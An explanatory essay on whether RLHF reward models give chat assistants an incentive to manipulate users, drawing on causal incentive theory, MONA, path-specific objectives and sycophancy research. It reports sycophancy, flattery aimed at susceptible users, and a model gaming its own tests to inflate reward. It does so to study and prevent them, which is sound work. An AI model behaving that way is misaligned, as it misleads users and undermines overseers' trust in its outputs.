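# Whether learned reward models pass on or remove the incentive to shape the user

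## How is a chat model trained against a reward model, and where does the user come in?

Companies that build chat assistants usually finish training them with reinforcement learning, in which a program produces attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and attempts with higher rewards become more likely. A chess program can take its reward from the result of the game. Open-ended conversation has no such result, so developers collect human judgements of replies, fit a neural network called the reward model to those judgements, and use its output as the reward. The chat model being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns the conversation so far into a reply. Developers normally keep the reward model frozen, meaning they do not update it, while the policy trains.

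Talking with the finished assistant may change people's beliefs or mood, or give them a new habit of asking it for advice. Whether training rewards the policy for causing such changes depends on the training set-up. In the usual set-up, no live user reads the replies that the reward model scores.

### One training step

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a fawning version of GPT-4o, briefly describes the usual training process. Developers take a base model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

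Suppose the prompt is a stored conversation in which a woman writes that she is about to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks what the assistant thinks. The policy samples four replies, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation about 0.61, so the first reply gets +1.63, the second gets 0 and the other two get −0.82 each. The update raises the probability of the first reply and lowers that of the last two, in proportion to those numbers. The laboratory Reflection describes the same rule in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how it trained its own model. The next step draws another stored conversation, and the woman never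 receives any of the four replies.

In the usual training of a language model, the reply does not determine the next prompt, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This differs from most reinforcement learning, such as training on a game, where each move changes the position from which the next move starts. However, developers can also train language models over several turns.

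Developers add a penalty for drift, because a policy that followed the score alone could wander off into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The full objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the conversation so far, y is a reply sampled from the policy π, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is a reference model, normally the one from which training started. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's replies have moved from the reference: it is the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The number β sets the price of moving. If training reached the optimum of this expression, a reply that scored 0.2 above another would see its odds against that other reply multiplied by e^(0.2/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.1 and only 1.22 when β is 1. Some developers also let the anchor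 move. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints as the reference for Meta's social chat models.

The penalty depends only on distance from the reference. It makes no difference to it why a reply scores well.

### Where the scores come from

The older kind of reward model is an annotator preference model. Paid raters read a conversation and two candidate replies and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise contests, turns a pair of scores into a probability that the first reply wins:

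P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting means adjusting the network so that the replies which raters chose come out ahead of the ones they rejected. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that fitting makes as small as possible, is

L = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

If the network scores the chosen reply one point higher than the rejected one, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are tied and 1.31 if the rejected reply leads by one point. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score would not change the loss, and a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

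A user-signal reward model rests on something else: what a real user did after reading the reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted one to heart reactions, and Nie and colleagues tried several signals, among them thumbs-up reactions and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Such signals arrive one reply at a time, with no second reply to compare, so the fitting uses a binary loss:

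L = −[ s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y))) ]

Here s is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and σ(u) is the network's predicted probability of a reaction. A prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30 if the user reacts and 0.11 if not. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the prediction matches how often users reacted to similar replies in similar conversations.

A rater labels a reply to a stranger in a stored conversation, while a user labels a reply to herself, after it has reassured or annoyed her. But neither formula takes the person as an input. Once fitted, the reward model computes a number from x and y alone, so it can detect a user's mood or convictions only from the text.

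Users contribute early in ordinary training. Some wrote the stored conversations, and some users, or the raters, supplied the labels. Users are not involved again until the company releases the finished policy.

Recent training mixes this kind of reward with others. In 2025 OpenAI said its signals were meant to measure, among other things, correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the responses. For qualities such as helpfulness, which a program cannot easily check, Reflection combined automatic checks, written rubrics applied by a judge model, and generative reward models, which are language models used as scorers and calibrated to human judgements. Other laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one general sentence on post-training and mentions crowd workers who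 do "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Human preference is still used to train current models, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the total reward depends on it.

### User state, channel and incentive

The user state is the user's beliefs, moods, preferences and habits, all of which a reply can change. A channel is a causal route from the policy's reply, through a change in the user state, to the reward that trains the policy. A reply that leaves someone anxious for a week creates a channel only if the anxiety alters something that later affects the policy's reward. An incentive to shape the user exists when a policy earns more training reward by changing the user state. This incentive is a property of the reward and can exist whether or not the policy intends or plans to change the user.

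Having an incentive is also different from acting on it. Reflection's report has a useful piece of arithmetic on this. Suppose that a share p of the policy's replies shows some behaviour, and that those replies score g standard deviations above the alternatives. The log-odds of the behaviour, L, then change at roughly the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. With g the same, a behaviour found in 1% of replies gains ground about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them, and a behaviour that the policy never produces does not grow at all, however large the reward for it. Reflection ran into this when it wanted its model to admit ignorance. The starting policy rarely did so, and the team had to add worked examples of abstaining before reinforcement learning had anything to strengthen. By the company's account the equation also predicted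 which misbehaviours would grow or shrink under a given reward. That is a self-reported result on one family of models, but the qualitative point follows from the way the update works: training can only reinforce what the policy samples.

Unintended incentives do affect a model's behaviour, though. Cursor, which makes programming tools, based part of its Composer model's reward on the model's code edits, so asking the user a question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and that its editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward.

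Behaviour can also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, the growing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured replies containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The reward was applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet use of the words grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. Finding a habit in one setting is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded it there.

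A policy can also affect users purely as a side effect. Suppose developers train a mathematics tutor only on whether its final answers are correct. The tutor will still change what students believe, and perhaps how they feel about mathematics, but its reward would be the same if no student ever read its answers. This influence could be harmful, but closing a channel from users to the reward would not remove it, because the influence does not depend on one.

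### Four ways to arrange the training

Whether a channel exists depends largely on what happens after the reply. In the restaurant example, the reply is scored and the training step ends. Developers have other options, and the table lists the four that matter most.

| Arrangement | What produces the text after the reply | What produces the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history training | Nothing; the step ends with the reply | A frozen reward model, or another fixed check | The reinforcement learning stage of Nie and colleagues |
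| Whole-conversation training with a simulated user | A language model or script that plays the user | A reward model, judge model or rule applied to the conversation or its outcome | Multi-turn tool tasks in the *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Direct training on users' feedback | A live user | That user's own reaction, converted into a number | Composer, as Jackson and colleagues describe it |
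| Retraining loop | Between rounds, live users of the released model; within a round, as in the arrangement that the developer has chosen | A new reward model in each round, fitted to freshly collected judgements | The successive versions that Nie and colleagues released |

Nie and colleagues hold part of a conversation fixed and optimise only the final response. They chose this to avoid the complexity of simulating whole conversations, accepting that the stored history may not resemble what the current policy would have produced. The user's lines in that history are already written, so the policy's reply cannot change them.

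With a simulated user, the user's later messages do depend on the model's earlier replies, and an early reply can get credit for a reward many turns later. In Reflection's training for general tool use, 59% of the tasks used a simulated user, with about 13 turns and 30 tool calls each. The simulated user was either a scripted persona or a model that gave details when asked. Reflection scored these tasks by rules and rubrics, giving full marks if every criterion was met and zero otherwise. Pleasing the simulated user therefore earned nothing in itself unless it was one of the criteria. A developer could instead score the same conversations with a model of user approval.

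Cursor serves a version of Composer to its customers and turns their responses into reward signals, so it needs neither a simulation nor a stored judgement. It can release an updated version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues say they use this method because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Retraining can be added to any of the other arrangements. A reward model that stays frozen within one round is replaced in the next, and the people who supply the new conversations and labels may have been talking to the previous policy for months. Lambert's textbook describes leading models by 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, although the companies have not published full details.

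In fixed-history training, the woman with the restaurant never reads the four replies, so any effect they might have had on her confidence can't change the reward. But the score is an estimate of human approval, fitted to the reactions of people who did read replies, and their approval may have depended on how those replies affected them. Does the frozen reward model pass on to the policy the incentive to shape the user, or only a preference for text that people once approved of? And does the answer change once a simulated user can write back, or once the next reward model learns from people whom the last policy has already influenced?

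## When does a frozen reward model give no reward for changing the user?

In fixed-history training, a frozen reward model gives the policy no reward for changing the user, and the proof is short. Write h for a stored history, meaning the conversation up to the point where the policy has to answer, and D for the dataset of such histories. Leaving the drift penalty aside for a moment, training maximises

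J(π) = E[ r(h, y) ], with h drawn from D and y drawn from π(y | h)

Let z′ be the user's state after reading y, for example how sure the woman with the restaurant would feel about her investment. The reply may affect z′ a great deal, but r takes only h and y as inputs, and neither depends on z′. The history was complete before the policy wrote anything, and the policy wrote the reply before it could affect the user.

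Suppose people in one population ignore everything an assistant tells them, and people in another believe all of it. Any given policy has the same J in both populations, because nothing in the formula differs between them. The ranking of policies is therefore also the same, including which policy comes first.

The same holds for each training step. An update moves the policy roughly in the direction

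E[ A(h, y) · ∇ log π(y | h) ]

where A is the group-adjusted score from the restaurant example and ∇ log π(y | h) is the direction in which the policy's weights must move to make y more likely. The best of the four replies had an A of +1.63. That number would be the same whether reading the reply would have doubled the woman's confidence or made her keep her savings. Putting the drift penalty back changes nothing, since it takes no account of the user either.

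The proof rules out extra reward for changing the user. It does not cover what the reward model learns when developers fit it to human approval, so the scores may still favour the sort of text that happens to change people.

### A test for incentives

The formula is enough to settle the restaurant case, but for more complicated arrangements it helps to have a general method. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to draw a decision problem as a diagram with decision nodes (what the agent chooses), utility nodes (what it is optimising) and chance nodes (everything else). Each arrow stands for a causal effect, and arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides. In one example, a system recommends a calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. The best intake depends on the person's physical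 activity, which the system can't measure, so it relies on a step count. The arrow goes from activity to step count, because resetting the counter would not change how far the person had walked.

That early version covered every variable an agent would gain from controlling, whether or not it could. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that this is too broad, because a chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to cause it. They limited the idea to variables that the agent's decision can affect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave the refined version its current name, the instrumental control incentive.

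To define it, take an agent that follows an optimal policy and receives utility U. Choose some other decision d, and let X_d be the value that the variable X would have had under d. Then keep the agent's original decision, change only X to X_d, and let the consequences run on to the utility. Call the result U_{X_d}. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

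E[ U_{X_d} | what the agent observed ] ≠ E[ U | what the agent observed ]

The comparison picks out the part of the decision's effect that passes through X and ignores the rest.

One can rule out an incentive without computing these expectations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to a utility node. The proof of the "only if" direction is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent does, so X_d equals X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X cannot change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive.

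A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Some numbers for the arrows would produce one, but the real numbers may not. If the diagram is right, a missing path guarantees that there is no incentive. The test also does not show how strong an incentive is.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the test with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. Attendance lies on a path from the decision to the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control it. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control illness.

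In fixed-history training, the decision is the reply Y and the utility is the score R. The stored history H has arrows to both, and Y has an arrow to R. If somebody were going to read the reply, the diagram would also include the user's later state Z′, with an arrow from Y. Z′ would still have no arrow to R, so there would be no path Y → Z′ → R and no instrumental control incentive on the user's state. In actual training nobody reads the reply, so the arrow from Y to Z′ is missing too. Either missing arrow is enough to rule out this incentive. The direct arrow from Y to R remains, so there is still an incentive to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

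### What the result depends on

A frozen reward model gives no reward for changing the user when three conditions hold. A developer can break any of them and still describe the reward model as learned from human preferences.

First, the reward model must not score anything that the user writes after the reply. Suppose a candid reply to the woman with the restaurant scores 1.2 and a flattering one scores 1.0. Fixed-history training favors the candid reply. Now suppose the same reward model also scores the user's next message, adding a point if the user sounds happy. If 40% of users sound happy after the candid reply and 80% after the flattering one, the expected totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so training favors the flattering reply because of its effect on the user's mood. The reward model's weights haven't changed, but its input now includes text that depends on the user's state, which opens the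 path Y → Z′ → next message → R.

The second condition is that the reward model must not depend on the current policy's outputs. This fails most plainly when a live rater replaces the reward model and scores each reply. A reply can then influence the rater's beliefs before she scores it, so it can get a higher score by misleading her. The condition fails more slowly when developers keep refitting the reward model during training to the judgements of people who are talking to the current policy. The replies change these people, who then give different labels, which change later scores.

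Whether an early reply gets any credit for those later scores depends on the third condition, that no credit flows back from later turns. Let d(h) be the share of training in which history h comes up. The expected score per reply is then

J(π) = Σ_h d(h) Σ_y π(y | h) · r(h, y)

A small change to the policy can raise J by improving the replies to each history. If the policy's earlier replies help produce those histories, the change can also raise J by altering d, the mix of histories. For example, a policy that made its users easier to please would produce more histories in which high scores are easy to get. In fixed-history training, d comes from a stored dataset, so the policy can't alter it. In a live or simulated conversation, d depends on the policy, and the incentive to alter it depends on whether the training algorithm gives the policy credit for that effect.

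Suppose reply A scores 1.0 and puts the user in a mood where the next reply will score 2.0, while reply B scores 1.2 and the next reply will score 1.5. An algorithm that adds up the scores from both turns favours A, by 3.0 to 2.7, but one that credits each reply only with its own score favours B, by 1.2 to 1.0, even though both conversations have two turns.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the current reward plus a discounted sum of the later ones:

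r_i + γ · r_{i+1} + γ² · r_{i+2} + …

Their method sets γ to zero, so that each action gets credit only for its own reward. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer adds to that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later. They use the path test to show that such an agent has an incentive to control its current reward but not any later state or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

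One experiment tested whether one-step credit changes what a model learns. Versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The first step earned reward for valid and correct tests, however little they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With one-step credit, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, on average over ten training runs. The experiment has no user and only two steps, but it resembles shaping a user in that an early action earns nothing extra at the time and makes a later score easier to get.

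Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge two limits of one-step credit. Multi-step exploits can return if the overseer's approval depends on how earlier actions actually turned out, which violates the second condition. The method also can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply, since a reply that agrees with the user may immediately score higher. Fixed-history training has the same weakness.

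### Rewarding a system as though the user had not changed

Fixed-history training stops at the reply, so the system can't gain reward through the reply's effect on the user. This doesn't work for a system whose job is a long series of interactions, such as a recommender that picks posts for someone every day. The posts influence the user's opinions and the opinions influence her clicks, so a recommender rewarded for clicks has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. It might, for instance, get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed training a separate model of the user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that model predicts. The recommender is still rewarded for showing her things she already likes, but it gets no reward for changing her opinions, because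 the prediction uses the opinions she started with.

A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), an online post about this design, gives an example that is easy to put into numbers. A site shows a user five links in succession, and she leaves as soon as she declines one. She clicks a link about cats half the time. She clicks her first panda link only 40% of the time, but reading that post makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks every later panda link. Five cat links bring in 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on), and five panda links bring in 2.0. A recommender that maximises real clicks will therefore show pandas. A frozen model of her original tastes gives every panda link a 40% chance, for a total of 0.66 predicted clicks, so a recommender trained on its predictions will show cats. The incentive to change her tastes disappears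 because the frozen model wrongly predicts that reading about pandas won't make her more likely to click later panda links.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a frozen reward model works only if it predicts whether the original user would click, without "baking in" the changes that earlier posts have made to her opinions. If its training data came from people who had already read several panda posts, the model would learn that panda links do very well. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The same comment objects that learning from one post per user would discard most of the available data. It adds that a site usually has to pool clicks from many people to model any one of them, which makes original and influenced opinions hard to tell apart.

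The reward model of a chat assistant differs from this design in both respects. It pools the judgements of many strangers, some of whom gave them midway through long conversations, after earlier replies had already influenced them. The current policy can't alter this reward model, just as it can't alter the frozen preference model, but that doesn't mean the scores reflect what an uninfluenced user would have wanted.

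### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) showed that the frozen preference model is one case of a broader method. They divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. State is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Nobody wants to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage, so it seems better to give the recommender no reason to influence them.

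Ordinary training rewards an action for its total effect on the return. A path-specific objective excludes any effect that passes through the delicate state. To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action, works out how the delicate state would have developed under that default, and scores the real action as though the delicate state had developed that way. The substituted value must not depend on anything the real action affects, or the score would again include effects that pass through the delicate state.

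Designers can choose the substitute by simulating a default policy they trust, writing a rule for how the state tends to evolve by itself, or holding the state at its present value. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt class the frozen preference model as the last of these, a fixed-state intervention. They suggest this intervention for cases where the designer can record the starting state and expects it to change little. People's tastes change over the years, so a frozen model would serve them less well as time passes.

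In their worked example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
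| Barge | Person falls in; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 0 + 10 = 10. The designer could add a penalty of 11 for barging, which would lower this total to −1 and make the long path better. But the designer would have to anticipate barging and know how large the penalty should be, and nobody knows the right penalty for changing something like a person's beliefs. The path-specific agent needs no penalty because its objective holds the person's position at "on the path". In its calculations, the short path gives no reward even after a push, so the best total it can get is 1, from the long path.

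If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path, because the calculation starts from where the person is now. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes knocks the person in by accident. It then takes the short path and averages 1.43 in ordinary reward, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging.

Similarly, fixed-history training can reward a chat model for responding well to a user whose anxiety shows in the stored text, but it never rewards the model for having made her anxious so that a comforting reply would score highly.

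Designers have a practical reason to prefer a single step where one is possible. With more than one step, they generally cannot establish a path-specific effect of this kind from experiments alone, and need a simulator or further assumptions. The effect depends on a combination that never occurs, in which the agent's action has all its usual consequences except those on the delicate state. Fixed-history training avoids the problem because it does not require estimating what would have happened next.

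### Influence without an incentive

The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects, such as those of the mathematics tutor. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same path test to define intention, and gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want the fire if he could get the money some other way, but he would want it just as much if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but did not intend to destroy the car.

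For this reason, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people are exposed to influences that pull in many directions. But they consider stability hard to prove, and say that earlier proposals for removing incentives relied on it without acknowledging it.

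Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's own simulation shows what happens without it. They used a model of a recommender built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A click gives the recommender a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more likely to come back. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever topics they see, whether or not they click. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated the preferences as delicate and the loyalty as robust, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They compared ordinary training with three path-specific versions, one for each way of choosing the substitute, over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions.

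All three versions reduced but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and hardly any effect on loyalty. Preferences moved somewhat even when the system chose articles at random and so had no aims. An accurate recommender increases the drift whatever its incentives, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

The drift in the simulation comes from a rule that its designers wrote in, so it is not evidence about how real people change. Whether chat assistants cause similar drift depends on how stable people's beliefs and habits are when they talk to an assistant every day, and a diagram can't show how stable they are.

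The path test describes optimal policies, but real trained policies are not optimal and can have tendencies that their reward never encouraged. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and when researchers moved the coin, it ran past it. A chat model might similarly have picked up persuasive habits from the text it first learned from or from another stage of training, and closing the channel would not remove them.

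Armstrong and Gorman raise a more awkward difficulty with the example of a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons. The system chooses an opponent for each new player, and it can get her to overvalue an expensive weapon by matching her with a stronger player who beats her with it. To remove the incentive, the designers predict her purchases from what she thought of the weapons before the match. This works when the system is choosing between an opponent with a plain sword and one with a flashy, expensive sword of the same quality. She learns from either loss that swords are useful, so the two losses differ only in how they change her opinion of the two weapons, and the prediction ignores that change.

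Then they replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Watching a mace in use teaches the player how to fight with one, so her knowledge of the game now changes along with her opinion of the weapons, and the designers have frozen only the opinion. The system has to predict what a player would buy if she had learned to use a mace but had not come to overvalue it, and its data include no such player. The data fit equally well whether opinions or knowledge drive purchases. If the system learns that knowledge drives them, it will predict high spending after a match against the mace and keep arranging such matches, just as it would if nothing had been frozen.

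A member of the team behind the design agreed in the comments that a system can still influence a variable it has no incentive to control, and said the team had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. Another commenter pointed out that designers could also freeze the player's knowledge, and then anything else that turned out to matter, but that each addition would make the system less able to do its job.

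Armstrong seems to be right that the distinction between a side effect and a goal gives little protection when the two reliably occur together. Fixed-history training avoids the failure in his example because it doesn't have to predict how an altered user would behave, but it doesn't prevent side effects that reliably accompany the goal. Suppose the reward model scores the text of reassuring replies slightly higher than that of candid ones. Training will then favour reassuring replies whether or not they reassure anyone. If reassurance also makes people rely on the assistant for decisions they used to make themselves, the released model will increase that dependence, although none of its reward was for doing so.

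## What does a reward model learn from approval labels?

A reward model may score reassuring replies above candid ones because people rate a reply after it has affected them. Their ratings reflect how they felt after reading it, so a model fitted to those ratings can score replies partly by their effect on people, even though its inputs don't include anyone's feelings.

Suppose 100 people in the same position as the woman with the restaurant read a reassuring reply, and it leaves 60 confident about the investment and 40 doubtful. Confident readers click thumbs-up 80% of the time and doubtful ones 30%, so 60 of the 100 approve (48 + 12). A candid reply leaves 20 confident and 80 doubtful, so at the same rates 40 approve (16 + 24). A network fitted with the binary loss will learn a score of about +0.41 for the reassuring reply and −0.41 for the candid one. This difference comes entirely from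 the readers' confidence, which the network has no data on.

In general, with z′ again standing for the user's state after reading,

P(approve | x, y) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | x, y) · P(approve | x, y, z′)

The first factor on the right is how often reply y leaves such readers in state z′. Summing over z′ removes the state from the formula, but the result still depends on how replies changed their readers. When training uses fixed histories and a frozen reward model, a reply can no longer affect the reward by changing the user. However, the scores still favor certain text because they include the average effect that past replies had on approval by changing users.

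Comparisons between two replies work in much the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), analyse the ideal case of unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then for each prompt the difference between two replies' scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. A prompt can be a whole conversation, so the reward model can learn a different average for each kind of history.

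When paid raters label replies, the labels depend on how a reply affects the rater. A confident tone may persuade the rater that an answer is right, but the relief of the user who asked the question can't affect the label. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement with a mistaken user because the reply feels more supportive or because the raters share the mistaken belief. Either can happen without the reply changing the rater's mind, and the label doesn't show whether it did. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies.

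A reward model can learn to give high scores to whatever wins approval at the moment of labelling, including flattery, agreement and a confident tone. Hidden errors can survive too, because a mistake that the rater misses doesn't lower the reply's label. The scores don't reflect effects that come after the label. If a reply leads a user to lose her savings a year later, nobody goes back to change the thumbs-up. The scores also don't reflect the effects of tactics that no labelled reply contained, except by accident, because the model can only estimate those effects from the tactics' resemblance to text it has seen. A new form of manipulation that would work on everybody could therefore score badly.

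### One susceptible user in five

An average can also hide an effect on a minority. Suppose one user in five is susceptible to flattery and the labels record these approval rates:

| | Flattering reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (20%) | 90% | 55% |
| Other users (80%) | 40% | 55% |
| Everyone | 50% | 55% |

If nothing in the history distinguishes the two groups, the reward model can learn only the bottom row. Flattery scores lower there, so training discourages it for everyone, including susceptible users. If the history reveals who is susceptible, the reward model can learn the rows above, where flattery scores higher only for susceptible users. A policy that flatters them and is plain with the rest would have an approval rate of 62% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 55%), compared with 55% for a policy that is always plain.

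The cue doesn't have to be reliable. If q is the probability, given the text, that this user is susceptible, the flattering reply's expected approval is 40% + 50% × q, which exceeds 55% when q is above 30%. Before any cue, q is 20%, so a cue is enough if it is more than about 1.7 times as common among susceptible users as among others. For example, a cue found in 60% of susceptible users' histories and 30% of other users' histories would raise q to a third and the flattering reply's expected approval to about 57%.

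An equation from Shapira and colleagues gives the effect on the policy. If training reaches the optimum, the share of replies showing some behaviour changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over replies with and without the behaviour, and Z is its average over all replies. Take β = 1, a policy that starts out flattering half the time, and log-odds of approval as the scores. For a visibly susceptible user m₁ is 9 and m₀ is 1.22, and the share of flattering replies rises from 50% to 88%. For a user who visibly isn't susceptible it falls to 35%, and where the text gives no clue it falls to 45%.

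None of these calculations depends on whether the reward model is frozen. Training rewards targeting susceptible users when visible cues identify them and the labels contain enough examples for the reward model to learn how the cue and the reply interact. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this kind of targeting in models trained directly on simulated users' feedback. Training on fixed histories still doesn't reward making a user susceptible, because whether the user is susceptible is already fixed by the stored history.

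### What raters' choices favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed look at whether real labels reward agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression fitted to these features correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, none changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

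A later audit makes this look weaker and more dependent on where the labels come from. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) pointed out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They graded 41,783 interactions from three datasets for how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and agreeable replies often did best where agreement was appropriate.

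The datasets differ most when users are wrong. When someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. That fits the conjecture about people labelling replies to their own prompts, although the datasets differ in many other ways and this is only one of several categories of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a reward model on any of these labels, so it is unknown how much of the bias a reward model would learn.

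They did find that agreement had a stronger advantage when the user's text showed little openness to disagreement, which is the kind of cue the example depends on. A reward model that takes the conversation as input could learn to score agreement higher for these users.

Finished assistants respond to cues about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender. Adding the matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile hardly changed the rate. The personas were synthetic, and the experiment can't show whether the models learned this behavior from a reward model or elsewhere.

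### What the fitted scores favour

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They collected 266 common misconceptions and paired replies that argued persuasively for each one with replies that corrected it. The preference model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because another preference model had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no explanation. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the sycophantic reply usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

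Optimising a policy against such scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. As N rose to 32, the chosen replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, repeating users' mistakes became more common, and so did praising work because the user liked it. When the researchers began the conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the same preference model chose less sycophantic replies. Its ranking therefore depended on what the user appeared to want.

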